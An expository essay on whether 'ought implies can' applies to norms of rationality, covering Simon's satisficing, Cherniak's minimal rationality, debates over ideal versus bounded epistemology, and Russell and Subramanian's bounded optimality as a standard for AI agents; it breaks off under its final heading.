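# "Ought implies can" for norms of rationality, and bounded optimality as a standard for AI agents

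## Why can no real agent be perfectly rational?

"Ought implies can" is the principle that an agent ought to do something only if it can do it. The principle is most familiar from ethics. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground after an accident, and Beth, a bystander, cannot lift it. Many people would conclude that Beth has no duty to lift the truck, although she may well have a duty to phone for help or comfort Abe.

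On the classical view of rationality, an agent ought to choose the action with the best expected result and never hold beliefs that contradict one another. People cannot always do this, and neither can computers or any other agent with finite time and memory. Someone who accepts "ought implies can" for reasoning as well as for duty will therefore reject this as a norm for finite agents and need a standard that they can meet. Philosophers dispute whether the principle applies to reasoning. The search for a more modest standard goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s.

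### The classical norms

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A bet that pays 10 units of utility with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so it beats a certain 4. In symbols, if V(s) is the utility of outcome s and P(s | a) is the probability of s given action a, then

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(s),

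where the sum runs over all the outcomes a could have. The classical rule is to take the action for which this sum is largest. Perfect rationality means following the rule at every instant, given the information received so far, with no allowance for the time computation takes. A perfectly rational chess player would have its reply ready the moment the opponent let go of the piece.

Two further norms require a person's beliefs to be consistent and deductively closed. Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, so someone who thinks that a bakery is open every day and also that it is closed on Sundays violates this norm. Beliefs are deductively closed if they include everything that follows from them. Anyone who met this second norm and accepted the axioms of geometry would already believe every theorem of geometry.

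Closure is the least attainable of these. The two reasons the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) are that any belief has infinitely many consequences, and that most of them are too complex for anyone to state even one in a lifetime. An agent can be consistent by believing very little, and Cherniak allows for this when he exempts creatures with "extremely conservative" habits of forming beliefs. It is much harder for an agent that believes a good deal to make sure its beliefs are consistent. Maximizing expected utility raises the same difficulty, since finding the best action can involve a deduction as hard as any in mathematics.

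### Checking 140 statements

A set of 140 atomic statements, such as "it is raining" or "the shop is open", is trivially consistent if the statements are independent, meaning that the truth of some settles nothing about the rest. But people also hold compound beliefs, such as "if it is raining, then either the shop is shut or the bus is late". A set of these compound beliefs is consistent only if some assignment of true or false to the 140 atomic statements makes every compound belief true.

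The most direct way to test whether a set of statements is consistent is a truth table, with one row for each way of marking the statements true or false. Each added statement doubles the number of rows, so a table for 140 statements has 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. A machine that checked 10^18 rows a second would take about 4.4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could check only about ten more statements in the same time.

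The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the example to a 1986 book by Cherniak, mistakenly describes the 1.4 × 10^42 items as "pairs of beliefs". There are only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs among 140 beliefs, which a computer could check almost instantly. Checking only pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. For example, "if p then q", "p" and "not q" cannot all be true, but any two of them can.

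The figure rules out only brute force. Whether every other method is hopeless too depends on whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Testing compounds for joint truth belongs to NP because a computer can quickly check whether a given marking of the statements makes all the compounds true. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the consensus is that they do, and a proof would establish that the hardest problems in NP, including this one, are intractable in the general case.

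If all of an agent's beliefs are plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", an efficient test for consistency exists, however many beliefs there are. So the calculation supports only the conclusion that, unless P equals NP, no agent has a method guaranteed to check every possible set of beliefs quickly. If beliefs can use "every" and "some" freely, no algorithm can decide all cases, even with unlimited time.

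### Simon: good enough instead of best

Perfect rationality also makes demands beyond logic. To apply the expected-utility rule, a chooser must put a definite value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes completely and consistently, and attach a probability to each. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists these requirements and reports "a complete lack of evidence" that people meet them, or could, in choices of any complexity. Simon proposed treating the chooser's limits as part of the choice problem. Limits on an animal's computing capacity restrict the actions open to it, just as its top running speed does, even though they are internal to the animal.

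His alternative, which he called satisficing from 1956 on, is to search until an option meets a preset standard and then take it. In his main example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and must answer each offer before seeing the next. If the first acceptable offer is $16,000, the seller takes it and never learns whether someone would have paid $25,000.

We can measure how much this costs the seller by comparing it with the optimal policy, which Simon worked out. On any day, the seller should refuse any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and he must sell by the third day.

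- On day three he takes what comes, which is worth $15,000 on average.
- On day two he should therefore refuse anything under $15,000. His expected price at the start of that day is (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3 = $16,000.
- On day one he should hold out for more than $16,000, and his expected price overall is (18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) / 3, or about $16,667.

A satisficer who settles for $15,000 on either of the first two days can expect (18,000 + 15,000 + 16,000) / 3, or about $16,333. That is about $333, or 2 percent, less than the optimal seller can expect, but the satisficer doesn't need to know any probabilities. The optimal seller needs what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers on every later day.

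The comparison favors satisficing because $15,000 happens to be a sensible threshold. With a threshold of $12,000, the seller would accept the first offer every time and average only $15,000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general objection that choosing a good threshold may be as hard as optimizing, in which case satisficing saves no computation. Simon answered that thresholds change with experience. A seller starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in, and someone who easily finds acceptable options begins to expect more. This is a plausible account of what people do, but it doesn't guarantee that they end up with a good threshold.

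The saving can be enormous when the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position, and stopping when he found one, he examined fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried. Unlike Beth, who isn't strong enough to lift the truck, a chess player is physically able to make the best move but has no way of finding out which move it is.

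Simon gave the contrast a general form in his 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, however it was produced. It is procedurally rational when it comes from appropriate deliberation. If the task is to find the cheapest diet that supplies certain nutrients, the substantive question is which diet that is, and the procedural question is how to find it with a reasonable amount of computation. The best solution can be impractical to find. A traveling salesman could in principle find the shortest route through a set of cities by comparing every route, but a problem of any substantial size has far too many routes to compare. In such cases, Simon wrote, "there is no point in prescribing a particular substantively rational solution" that no procedure can reach with acceptable effort.

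An economist might reply that satisficing is optimizing that takes into account the time and effort of further computation, so the best policy is to stop at some point short of the ideal answer. Simon accepted this description, but thought the problem had still changed in an important way, from characterizing the best solution to devising a workable procedure. He had already argued in 1955 that choosers do not generally know how much time and effort further search would take.

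"No point in prescribing" is close to "ought implies can", but weaker. A prescription that nobody can follow is useless as advice, but it may still correctly describe the best choice. Koomen (2024) observes in *Deliberating in the world* that many decision theorists hold this view, and do not count people's failure to maximize against maximizing as a standard. Koomen also charges that Simon took efficient use of time and effort to be a mark of rationality without explaining why. The charge seems fair. Simon's evidence about limits shows that people need something other than the classical rule to reason by, but concluding that the classical rule does not bind them requires a further premise about what norms are.

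### Cherniak: how rational must a believer be?

Cherniak came close to stating that premise in 1981, when he asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. He starts from the observation that we are good at predicting one another's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", expecting his opponent to run to rescue a hidden photograph and so reveal where it is. The prediction works only if people tend to act in ways that suit their beliefs and desires. Cherniak considers how strong this tendency must be and eliminates all but one of the possible answers.

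He begins with no rationality at all. On this view an agent believes whatever it would assent to, and nothing follows about what else it will think or do. Attributing beliefs would then yield no predictions, since every action would be as likely as every other. At the opposite extreme is ideal rationality, on which a believer would undertake every action that its own beliefs and desires make appropriate. No human being could pass this test, because people are in what Cherniak calls the finitary predicament: they have fixed limits on their cognitive capacities and on their time. The predicament is not peculiar to humans. A creature that could draw on the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would still be in it. What remains is minimal rationality. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences and choices that its beliefs and desires make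 appropriate. (Cherniak adds that it must not do too many inappropriate things, or a creature behaving at random would eventually qualify.)

He has three objections to the ideal conditions. First, we do not ordinarily deny that people hold a belief because they miss some of its consequences. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the axioms of number theory, and in 1981 nobody had found out, yet no one inferred that these people did not accept the axioms. Second, a theorist who adopted the ideal conditions would have to say that humans have no beliefs, and would lose the only workable means of predicting what they do. Third, a creature with limited resources and a wish to survive would be irrational even to try to meet the ideal, because it would nearly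 always have better uses for its time.

Cherniak rejected the defense, sometimes made by economists, that maximization is a harmless simplification like the perfectly elastic molecules in the theory of gases. Ideal reasoners would find most of mathematics trivial, so people differ from them by more than small errors around a correct average. For many situations, he thought a better comparison was phlogiston, a substance that chemists once mistakenly believed burning things release.

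"Some, but not necessarily all" is vague, and Cherniak used psychology to make it more precise. Anyone who attributes beliefs relies on what he calls a theory of feasible inferences, an empirical account of which inferences a given reasoner finds easy or hard. People readily infer "if not q then not p" from "if p then q", but have more trouble with arguments that rearrange "all" and "some". Memory also affects which inferences people make. A man who has in mind both that his trumpet playing angers the landlord and that he is playing the trumpet can hardly fail to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he has not yet put the two thoughts together, his failure to draw that conclusion is much less strange.

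The philosopher Daniel Dennett had written that the more irrationality we find in a creature, the weaker our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to it. Cherniak replied that some failures of inference are not evidence against having beliefs. If an inference would take a person longer than the time left before the heat death of the universe, failing to make it does not suggest that the person lacks the beliefs in question, provided he makes enough of the easier ones. "'Ought' seems to imply 'can' in this case", Cherniak wrote. He hedged the claim, applied it to the conditions for being a believer, and did not argue for the principle itself.

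Cherniak turns only later in the paper to what a believer ought to infer, and he distinguishes two theses. The descriptive thesis, minimal rationality, is that a creature that draws too few of the useful inferences does not have the beliefs at all. The normative thesis is that a rational believer makes all, and only, the feasible sound inferences that appear useful given its beliefs and desires. Cherniak aimed the normative thesis at the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who held that a person who believes p but fails to believe some consequence of p is open to criticism. Cherniak thought that soundness alone does not make an inference worth making. For example, someone who spent the day deriving "p and p" and "p and p and p" would make no logical error but would be wasting his life.

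Only the normative thesis states a norm of the kind at issue. People who pass the minimal test still forget things, overlook the obvious and miss conclusions they could have reached, and under the normative thesis these are failings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats minimal rationality as a relaxed normative standard, reports the common complaint that it is too permissive, since an agent that removed a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, would satisfy it. That would be absurd for a standard of good reasoning, but it is not a serious problem for Cherniak, who presents minimal rationality as one necessary condition for having beliefs.

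The word "all" in the normative thesis creates a further difficulty. An agent may be able to draw any one of a thousand useful inferences in the next minute, but not all of them. Cherniak partly answers this by appealing to usefulness, since an inference that crowds out something more valuable is not one the agent ought to make. But this requires a way to rank inferences against one another and against everything else the agent might do in that minute, and he gives no rule for doing so. He leaves the selection largely to unconscious mechanisms shaped by learning or natural selection, because an agent that had to reason about every choice of what to reason about would never begin.

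## Does "ought implies can" hold for rationality?

Simon stopped short of "ought implies can", and Cherniak used it without arguing for it. *Logical norms as defeasible obligations* (De Benedetto and Marra, 2024) gives a four-line version of the argument that depends on this principle. Let φ be something that logic appears to require of an agent, such as drawing a certain conclusion.

1. The agent ought to φ.
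2. If the agent ought to φ, then the agent can φ.
3. The agent cannot φ.
4. So it is not true that the agent ought to φ.

Lines 2 and 3 entail line 4, which contradicts line 1. Anyone who wants to keep line 1 therefore has to reject line 2 or line 3, or show that "ought" has different meanings in lines 1 and 2.

If "ought" implies "can", nobody has the supposed duty to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Someone who believes "I am in my office" would also have to believe "I am in my office or all penguins are robots", and the same goes for every other sentence that could follow the "or". There are infinitely many such sentences, and nobody can believe them all.

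The argument succeeds here only against the duty to believe all of the consequences. Anyone can believe the one about penguins, so if logic imposes a separate duty for each consequence, line 3 is false for many of these duties and the argument doesn't refute them. Deriving a single duty to fulfil them all requires a further principle, which logicians call agglomeration: if an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, it ought to do both. Agglomeration is hard to reconcile with "ought implies can", because a person may be able to keep either of two promises but not both. The argument refutes a separate duty only if the agent cannot reach that particular consequence, such as a theorem whose shortest proof would take more than a lifetime to read.

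### Which "can", and which "ought"?

Suppose a chess player has ten seconds left on her clock and only one move wins. A computer finds the move after the game, and she would have found it herself with another hour. Finding it was possible in principle and possible for a mind like hers, but not in the time left. Gardner, in *Reasons and Abilities*, similarly separates senses of "can" by distinguishing what a person is able to do as things stand, what she could do if her will were not weak, and what is humanly possible even if she would never manage it. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, takes "can" to mean having both the ability and the opportunity, and the chess player arguably had only the ability.

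"Ought" also has more than one sense. It can express a directive, which tells the player what to do now, or a standard for evaluating what she did. "Find the winning move" is useless to her as a directive, and it is hard to see how she could be at fault for not following it. The principle is therefore plausible for directives even with the strictest sense of "can", which takes the clock into account. A looser sense would allow directives that she has no way of following.

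A chess annotator can rightly mark a move as a mistake even if no human could have found the better move in the ten seconds the player had. The annotator's standard plausibly implies "can" only in the loosest sense, that some possible player could meet it. Even this loose sense rules out standards that no one could possibly meet, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teacher who awards an A only to students who show that 0 = 1.

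### Standards that people cannot meet

In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Conee defend the view that a belief is justified exactly when it fits the believer's evidence. They consider the objection that forming the fitting belief might be beyond normal human capacities. Part of their reply is that even if more beliefs fit the evidence than a person can hold at once, each may still be attainable on its own. But they also deny that what is justified must be feasible, and they offer three cases. Some teachers set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach. Some standards of artistic excellence cannot be met by anyone. And if the attitude that best fits a person's evidence were beyond normal cognitive limits, it would still be the justified one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this last case with Belinda, whose evidence shows that her son committed a crime, but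 who is psychologically unable to assess such disturbing evidence properly.

The encyclopedia's author finds the first two cases weak because some students can get a grade that most cannot, and an artistic standard that no possible human could meet would be odd. The cases are also weak because they concern standards for evaluating work, which a defender of "ought implies can" for directives can accept. A student who gets a B has not broken a rule, and a mediocre painter has not failed in a duty. Feldman and Conee themselves say that their principle "does not instruct anyone to believe anything". They describe a paranoid man who cannot help believing that someone is spying on him, and argue that his belief is unjustified but that he does not deserve blame for it.

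Belinda's case is harder to dismiss, because many people would say outright that she ought to believe her son is guilty. Feldman and Conee would agree, since they treat "justified" and "epistemically obligatory" as equivalent. But Belinda is unable to believe it because of distress, not because she lacks memory or computing power. Her case suggests that some inabilities don't excuse a believer, but it doesn't show that none do, so a defender of the principle needs a way to tell which ones excuse.

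### Which limits count?

Jennifer Carr doubts there is any principled way to do this. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends the study of what a perfectly rational believer without computational limits would believe, and holds that the norms for such a believer apply to actual people, who fail to satisfy them.

The defence begins with the meaning of "ought". On a standard account in linguistics, a claim about what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on the circumstances that the speaker holds fixed. The person ought to do what they do in the best possibilities consistent with those circumstances. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only in the second is it held fixed that she is an hour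 away at 5:40.

On this account, every "ought" implies a "can" in the sense of compatibility with whatever the speaker holds fixed. This greatly weakens the four-line argument. If line 1 holds no cognitive limits fixed and line 3 does, the two lines do not conflict, just as the two statements about Kerry do not.

Carr then argues that only the ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they depend neither on convention nor on an arbitrary choice of what to hold fixed. People commonly accept limited computing power, storage and processing speed as excuses, but not unreliable rules of thumb, delusional reasoning or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Carr finds no sharp difference between the two groups. Many biases are as universal among humans as limited memory is, and people can improve their memory and deduction with practice, just as they can correct their biases. In ethics,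 what a person can do depends on that person. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give away $123 billion, but nobody with less money does. Yet philosophers who relax the norms of rationality to allow for human limits make no further allowance for the individual conspiracy theorist.

Convention partly determines which rules of inference people accept as rational. Suppose someone infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The step is valid, and a perfect reasoner could take it, but by ordinary standards it is a lucky guess. Carr follows the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci in explaining this by people's need to rely on one another's testimony. A community cannot check every valid rule, so its members settle on a small shared set and treat other rules as irrational, though a different set might have served equally well.

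Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes that the limits that count are those of the agent's cognitive architecture, the machinery that stays the same over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not the particular beliefs held in it. Nobody can change their architecture at the moment of choice. But the same architecture can run a reliable or an unreliable rule of thumb, so agents are excused for having a small memory but not for using a bad rule. Thorstad accepts that what is rational varies with individual ability, and sees no need to adopt Dogramaci's picture. One could instead hold, for example, that agents should reason in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate.

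Thorstad's criterion sorts Carr's list well, but its sense of "can" is fairly loose. Carr mentions somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. Patients who see proof that the limb is theirs invent elaborate stories about whose it is. A delusion about one limb doesn't seem to be a feature that stays the same from task to task, so the criterion would probably count it as irrational, even though the patient cannot give it up. If so, the criterion concerns what a mind with the same general machinery could do, which may be more than this patient can do now.

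Tomat (2025), in *Bounded Epistemic Rationality and Norms of Inquiry*, sides with Thorstad, holding that people are not irrational if they cannot keep ten items in working memory, but are irrational if they fill it with things irrelevant to the question at hand. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that robust norms need more than idealized epistemology, because someone has to confirm that its central results also hold in other contexts. This seems to be the sense in which scientists call a model robust when its results survive a change in its assumptions. Carr uses the word differently, so an ideal norm could be robust in one sense and not in the other.

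### Should people approximate the ideal?

Someone who grants that people cannot be perfectly rational might still treat perfect rationality as a target and want people to get as close as they can. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's suggestion that we imagine "an angel perched inside the thinker's head", who knows all the thinker's mental states and carries out any calculation needed. Wedgwood's *Epistemic Teleology* treats rationality as a matter of degree, but it defines what a thinker is required to do as whatever is common to the most rational of the possibilities under consideration, which may be only the ones available to her at the time. A thinker who falls short of the angel can therefore be less than fully rational without violating any such requirement.

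If ideal rationality is a target, we need to know what counts as close to it. A person who has already broken one ideal rule may do better to break another, so getting close may not mean following as many of the rules as possible. Suppose a man is 99 percent sure, for no reason, that a coin has two heads, when a reasonable starting probability would be 1 percent. He tosses it once and gets heads. If he follows the standard rule for updating probabilities, he becomes 99.5 percent sure. If he breaks the rule and adopts the probability that a reasonable person would now have, he ends up at about 2 percent. Carr gives a backup norm of this kind for people with bad starting probabilities. Carr also doubts that the second-best beliefs are always those nearest to the ideal ones. The person who leaps to Lagrange's theorem has moved nearer to what a perfect reasoner believes, but the leap is still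 irrational by ordinary standards.

Cherniak points out that even trying to achieve perfect consistency can be irrational. This is a decisive objection to the rule that people should pursue it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that consistent beliefs are better than inconsistent ones, since a state can be better even for someone who shouldn't pursue it, just as a spotless house may be better than a dusty one even for someone who has no time to clean.

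Cherniak also rejected the comparison with simplified models in physics, and Hooker's *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994) develops the point. Some idealizations, such as a frictionless plane, only simplify quantities, and a physicist can reverse them by putting the friction back. Others remove essential structure from the theory. A reasoner who sees every consequence at once doesn't need to search its memory or decide what to think about next, so a theory of that reasoner doesn't explain how to do either well.

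Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, avoids part of the difficulty by starting from the ideal that human beings might hope to achieve and then describing how people fall short of it. This ideal respects "ought implies can" if "can" means what is humanly possible, but not always if it means what a given person can do today.

### Three ways to resolve the conflict

Gilbert Harman concluded in 1986, partly because of cases like the penguin sentence, that logic has no special bearing on how people should reason. Later writers, beginning with John MacFarlane in 2004, have mostly tried to preserve a connection between logic and reasoning by weakening the norm. De Benedetto and Marra trace how these "bridge principles" get weaker as counterexamples accumulate. The simplest principle is that if A entails B, someone who believes A ought to believe B. The penguin sentence is no longer a counterexample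 if the principle applies only when she is considering B. Cases in which she has good evidence against B are avoided by replacing "ought to believe" with "has reasons to believe". A version from Florian Steinberger's work applies only if she also believes that A entails B.

Each change removes a demand that people can't meet, but the last versions are very weak. Someone who believes A and believes B, but suspends judgment on "A and B", seems to have violated a requirement, not just failed to respond to a reason. And if a norm applies only to people who have noticed an entailment, someone who misses an obvious entailment doesn't violate it.

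De Benedetto and Marra prefer to keep the strong norm and treat it as defeasible. They borrow from ethics the idea of a prima facie obligation, a real obligation that a weightier one can override. Agents have a prima facie obligation to draw every valid inference, but they also have prima facie obligations to save time, effort, attention and memory. What an agent ought to do all things considered depends on how these obligations weigh against each other. "Ought implies can" applies only to this all-things-considered "ought", so lines 1 and 2 use "ought" in different senses and the contradiction is resolved.

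It is not clear that the principle can be limited to final verdicts. Vranas defends it for pro tanto obligations, which are those that other obligations can override. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to what the agent has the ability and opportunity to do. If this argument also holds for belief, the contradiction returns. De Benedetto and Marra could answer that believing is not an action, but they would then have to explain why "ought implies can" applies to belief even in the final verdict. Their view also implies that everyone leaves infinitely many obligations unfulfilled at every moment, which is hard to accept when the obligations concern beliefs about penguins.

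De Benedetto and Marra's treatment of the preface paradox is doubtful for another reason. In the paradox, an author believes each sentence of a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake, so the author's beliefs are inconsistent. De Benedetto and Marra argue that the author of a three-sentence book ought to believe that the whole book is true, but that with a thousand sentences the inference exceeds human attention. But if each of a thousand independent sentences has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent, so even a reasoner with unlimited attention would doubt that the whole book is true.

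The remaining option is to treat ideal and bounded rationality as two legitimate kinds of assessment. Thorstad calls this the weak reading of the dispute, on which the study of bounded rationality adds something that ideal theories leave out. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, it depends on the agent's limits, and ideal theories that ignore those limits are wrong about it. Thorstad leans toward the strong reading, by analogy with action. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and we do not posit a second kind of rational action that ignores limits on physical strength.

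The analogy seems inconclusive. People do apply standards to physical performance that ignore the performer's limits, as when judges score a dive against a perfect ten, and the chess annotator judges thought in the same way. As long as such assessments make sense, "ought implies can" supports only the weak reading. It shows that perfect rationality is not a sound directive for finite agents, but not that it is a mistaken standard of evaluation. The strong reading needs a further argument that the evaluative standard is not a standard of rationality.

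### Feasible but not worth doing

Even where "ought implies can" holds, it only removes requirements. The chess player with ten seconds left has no duty to find the winning move, but she can still play one of several reasonable moves, blunder, or let her time run out. The principle gives her no reason to prefer one of these options to another.

Many arguments that appear to rest on whether people can do something rest instead on whether it is worth the time and effort. Thorstad gives the example of a trip from Oxford to London. A healthy person can walk it, but walking might be irrational when there is a train. Tomat says "ought implies can" should excuse people from, among other things, a complex statistical analysis to find the best yogurt in the store. But plenty of shoppers could carry one out. The analysis is wrong because it might take an hour and yield a slightly better yogurt, and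 it would be just as wrong for a professional statistician. De Benedetto and Marra also conflate the two when they describe infeasible inferences as ones that considerations of time and effort outweigh. If nobody can make an inference, it is not an option, so there is nothing to weigh.

Thorstad gives three reasons why it is often rational to use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the evidence or skip some of the inferences. One is that a heuristic may be nearly as accurate as a more demanding method and take far less effort. Another is that nobody can be required to use a method they are unable to use. A faster mind would weaken the first reason by reducing the effort of some demanding methods enough to make them worth using, and the second by making some impossible methods possible.

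The third reason is that a simple rule is sometimes more accurate than a complex one. If a shopkeeper has ten days of sales figures, a formula with ten adjustable terms can match all ten exactly and still predict tomorrow's sales worse than the plain average, because it also fits the chance variation in those days. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Thorstad points out that it can favor heuristics even when ability and effort are not at issue. Overfitting counts against complicated rules, but it isn't clearly an objection to perfect rationality, because an ideal reasoner would give the ten-term formula only as much weight as the evidence supported.

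The argument from cost also differs from the argument from ability in requiring a common scale for the benefits of thinking and the time it takes. To show that the yogurt analysis is a waste of time, one has to compare the expected improvement in the yogurt with the value of an hour. Expected utility is the classical way to make that comparison, so someone who makes this argument can keep it as the measure of success and reject only the assumption that thinking uses up nothing of value.

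## How does bounded optimality make feasibility part of the standard?

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for AI under which the best program is the one with the highest expected utility among all those that a given machine can run. Classical theories instead use expected utility to judge which action is best.

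### Four goals for AI

They compare four properties that a designer might want an AI system to have: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality.

Perfect rationality is the classical norm. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments, because computation takes time. Theorists still find the idea useful. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the ideal version of AIXI ignores the agent's own computation.

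A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to think. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. AI researchers had mostly designed programs of this kind and then tried to speed them up, according to Russell and Subramanian, who suspected but could not prove that such programs are poor starting points for agents that have to act on time.

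For each decision, a metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of a series of computations and the action they lead to. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good described a similar idea, "type II rationality", which he defined as maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. (Type I rationality ignores them.) In a chess game with a time limit for each move, a type II player would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it can find within the limit.

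But choosing which positions to examine also takes computation, and it can be harder than choosing the move. A player who knew which dozen positions would reveal the best move would already know a lot about which move was best.

Conitzer and Sandholm made this objection precise in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003). In one example, a newspaper company has a few hours at night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city, so one extra hour can change the whole plan. They proved that dividing up the time is in general among the hardest problems in NP, even if the company knows exactly how much each hour would save. The problem becomes easy if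 each additional hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before, but many algorithms have a setup phase that produces no savings.

Adding another level of reasoning to manage the metalevel does not remove the difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) observes that each level an agent adds to account for the computation used by the level below also uses computation.

The objection is only to full metalevel rationality as a standard, and metareasoning can still be useful. Russell and Subramanian accept that simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, work well in practice. More recently, *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a language-model agent that reasons explicitly about what work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.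 A program that spends some of its time on metareasoning may be the best one available if the benefit outweighs the time lost.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well, in expectation over the given environments, as any other program its architecture can run. The term goes back to Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). Horvitz was interested in problems such as medical diagnosis, where delay can do harm, and credited Good with the earliest discussion of how decision theory could account for the resources that inference uses. He used "bounded optimality" to mean getting the most utility out of computation, on one problem or a stream of them, given assumptions about the problems to expect and the limits on resources. He also warned that the notion may not be well defined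 in every context, and that an agent trying to confirm its own bounded optimality in real time could use so much computation that its answer lost value.

In *Do the right thing*, Russell and Wefald (1991) treated rationality as a property of programs within a finite architecture and of their behavior over time, rather than of individual decisions. Russell and Subramanian defined this idea exactly and proved that some simple agents satisfy the definitions.

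The change matters because a good program can make bad decisions. Suppose a chess program never considers giving up its queen. It will occasionally miss a win, and in those games a metalevel rational player would have spent its time differently. But the program saves time in every other position, and the time saved may gain it more points over a season than it loses by missing those wins. If so, the program could be bounded optimal even though some of its decisions are mistakes.

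Limits on programs can also change which behavior is rational. Russell and Subramanian cite a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If each player is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, an equilibrium exists in which they cooperate nearly all the time. The number of states only has to be less than exponential in the number of rounds.

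### The definition

Russell and Subramanian begin with the agent function, written f. It maps everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next, which may be nothing if the agent is still thinking. Let E be the environment, or a range of possible environments with a probability for each. V(f, E) is then the expected utility of what happens when an agent with function f acts in E. A perfectly rational agent has the function

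f_opt = the f that maximizes V(f, E), out of all possible agent functions.

Nothing in this formula refers to a machine. The architecture, M, comes in when someone tries to build the agent. M runs a program, l, one time step at a time, and can carry out only a finite number of instructions in each step. Running l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). The feasible agent functions are those that some program produces in this way:

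Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}.

The value of a program is the value of the function it produces, so V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E). A bounded optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = the l that maximizes V(l, M, E), out of all programs that M can run.

The two formulas use the same measure of value and differ only in the options they compare. The best feasible function can never be worth more than f_opt and is usually worth less. The best feasible function also depends on the machine, whereas f_opt would be the same for a pocket calculator and a supercomputer.

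Feasibility is a much narrower notion than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible on M only if a program running on M gives that output on time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game and ignores its clock would eventually compute an optimal move for any position. But its agent function maps the first hour of a tournament game to "do nothing", and the program loses on time before it makes a move. A function that wins as many points as possible would have to produce a move before time runs out. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer could play as f_opt prescribes against human grandmasters.

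There is always a best program for a given computer, because its memory can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score. A satisficing standard may be impossible to meet, because the threshold can be set too high for any program to reach.

The definition contains no separate norms for belief. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the agent need not represent it, calculate expected utilities or reason at all. Consistency matters only if it helps the agent act well. A program that tried to check 140 beliefs for consistency with a truth table before every action would score very badly. A program could be bounded optimal while tolerating some contradictions.

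### How much of this is "ought implies can"?

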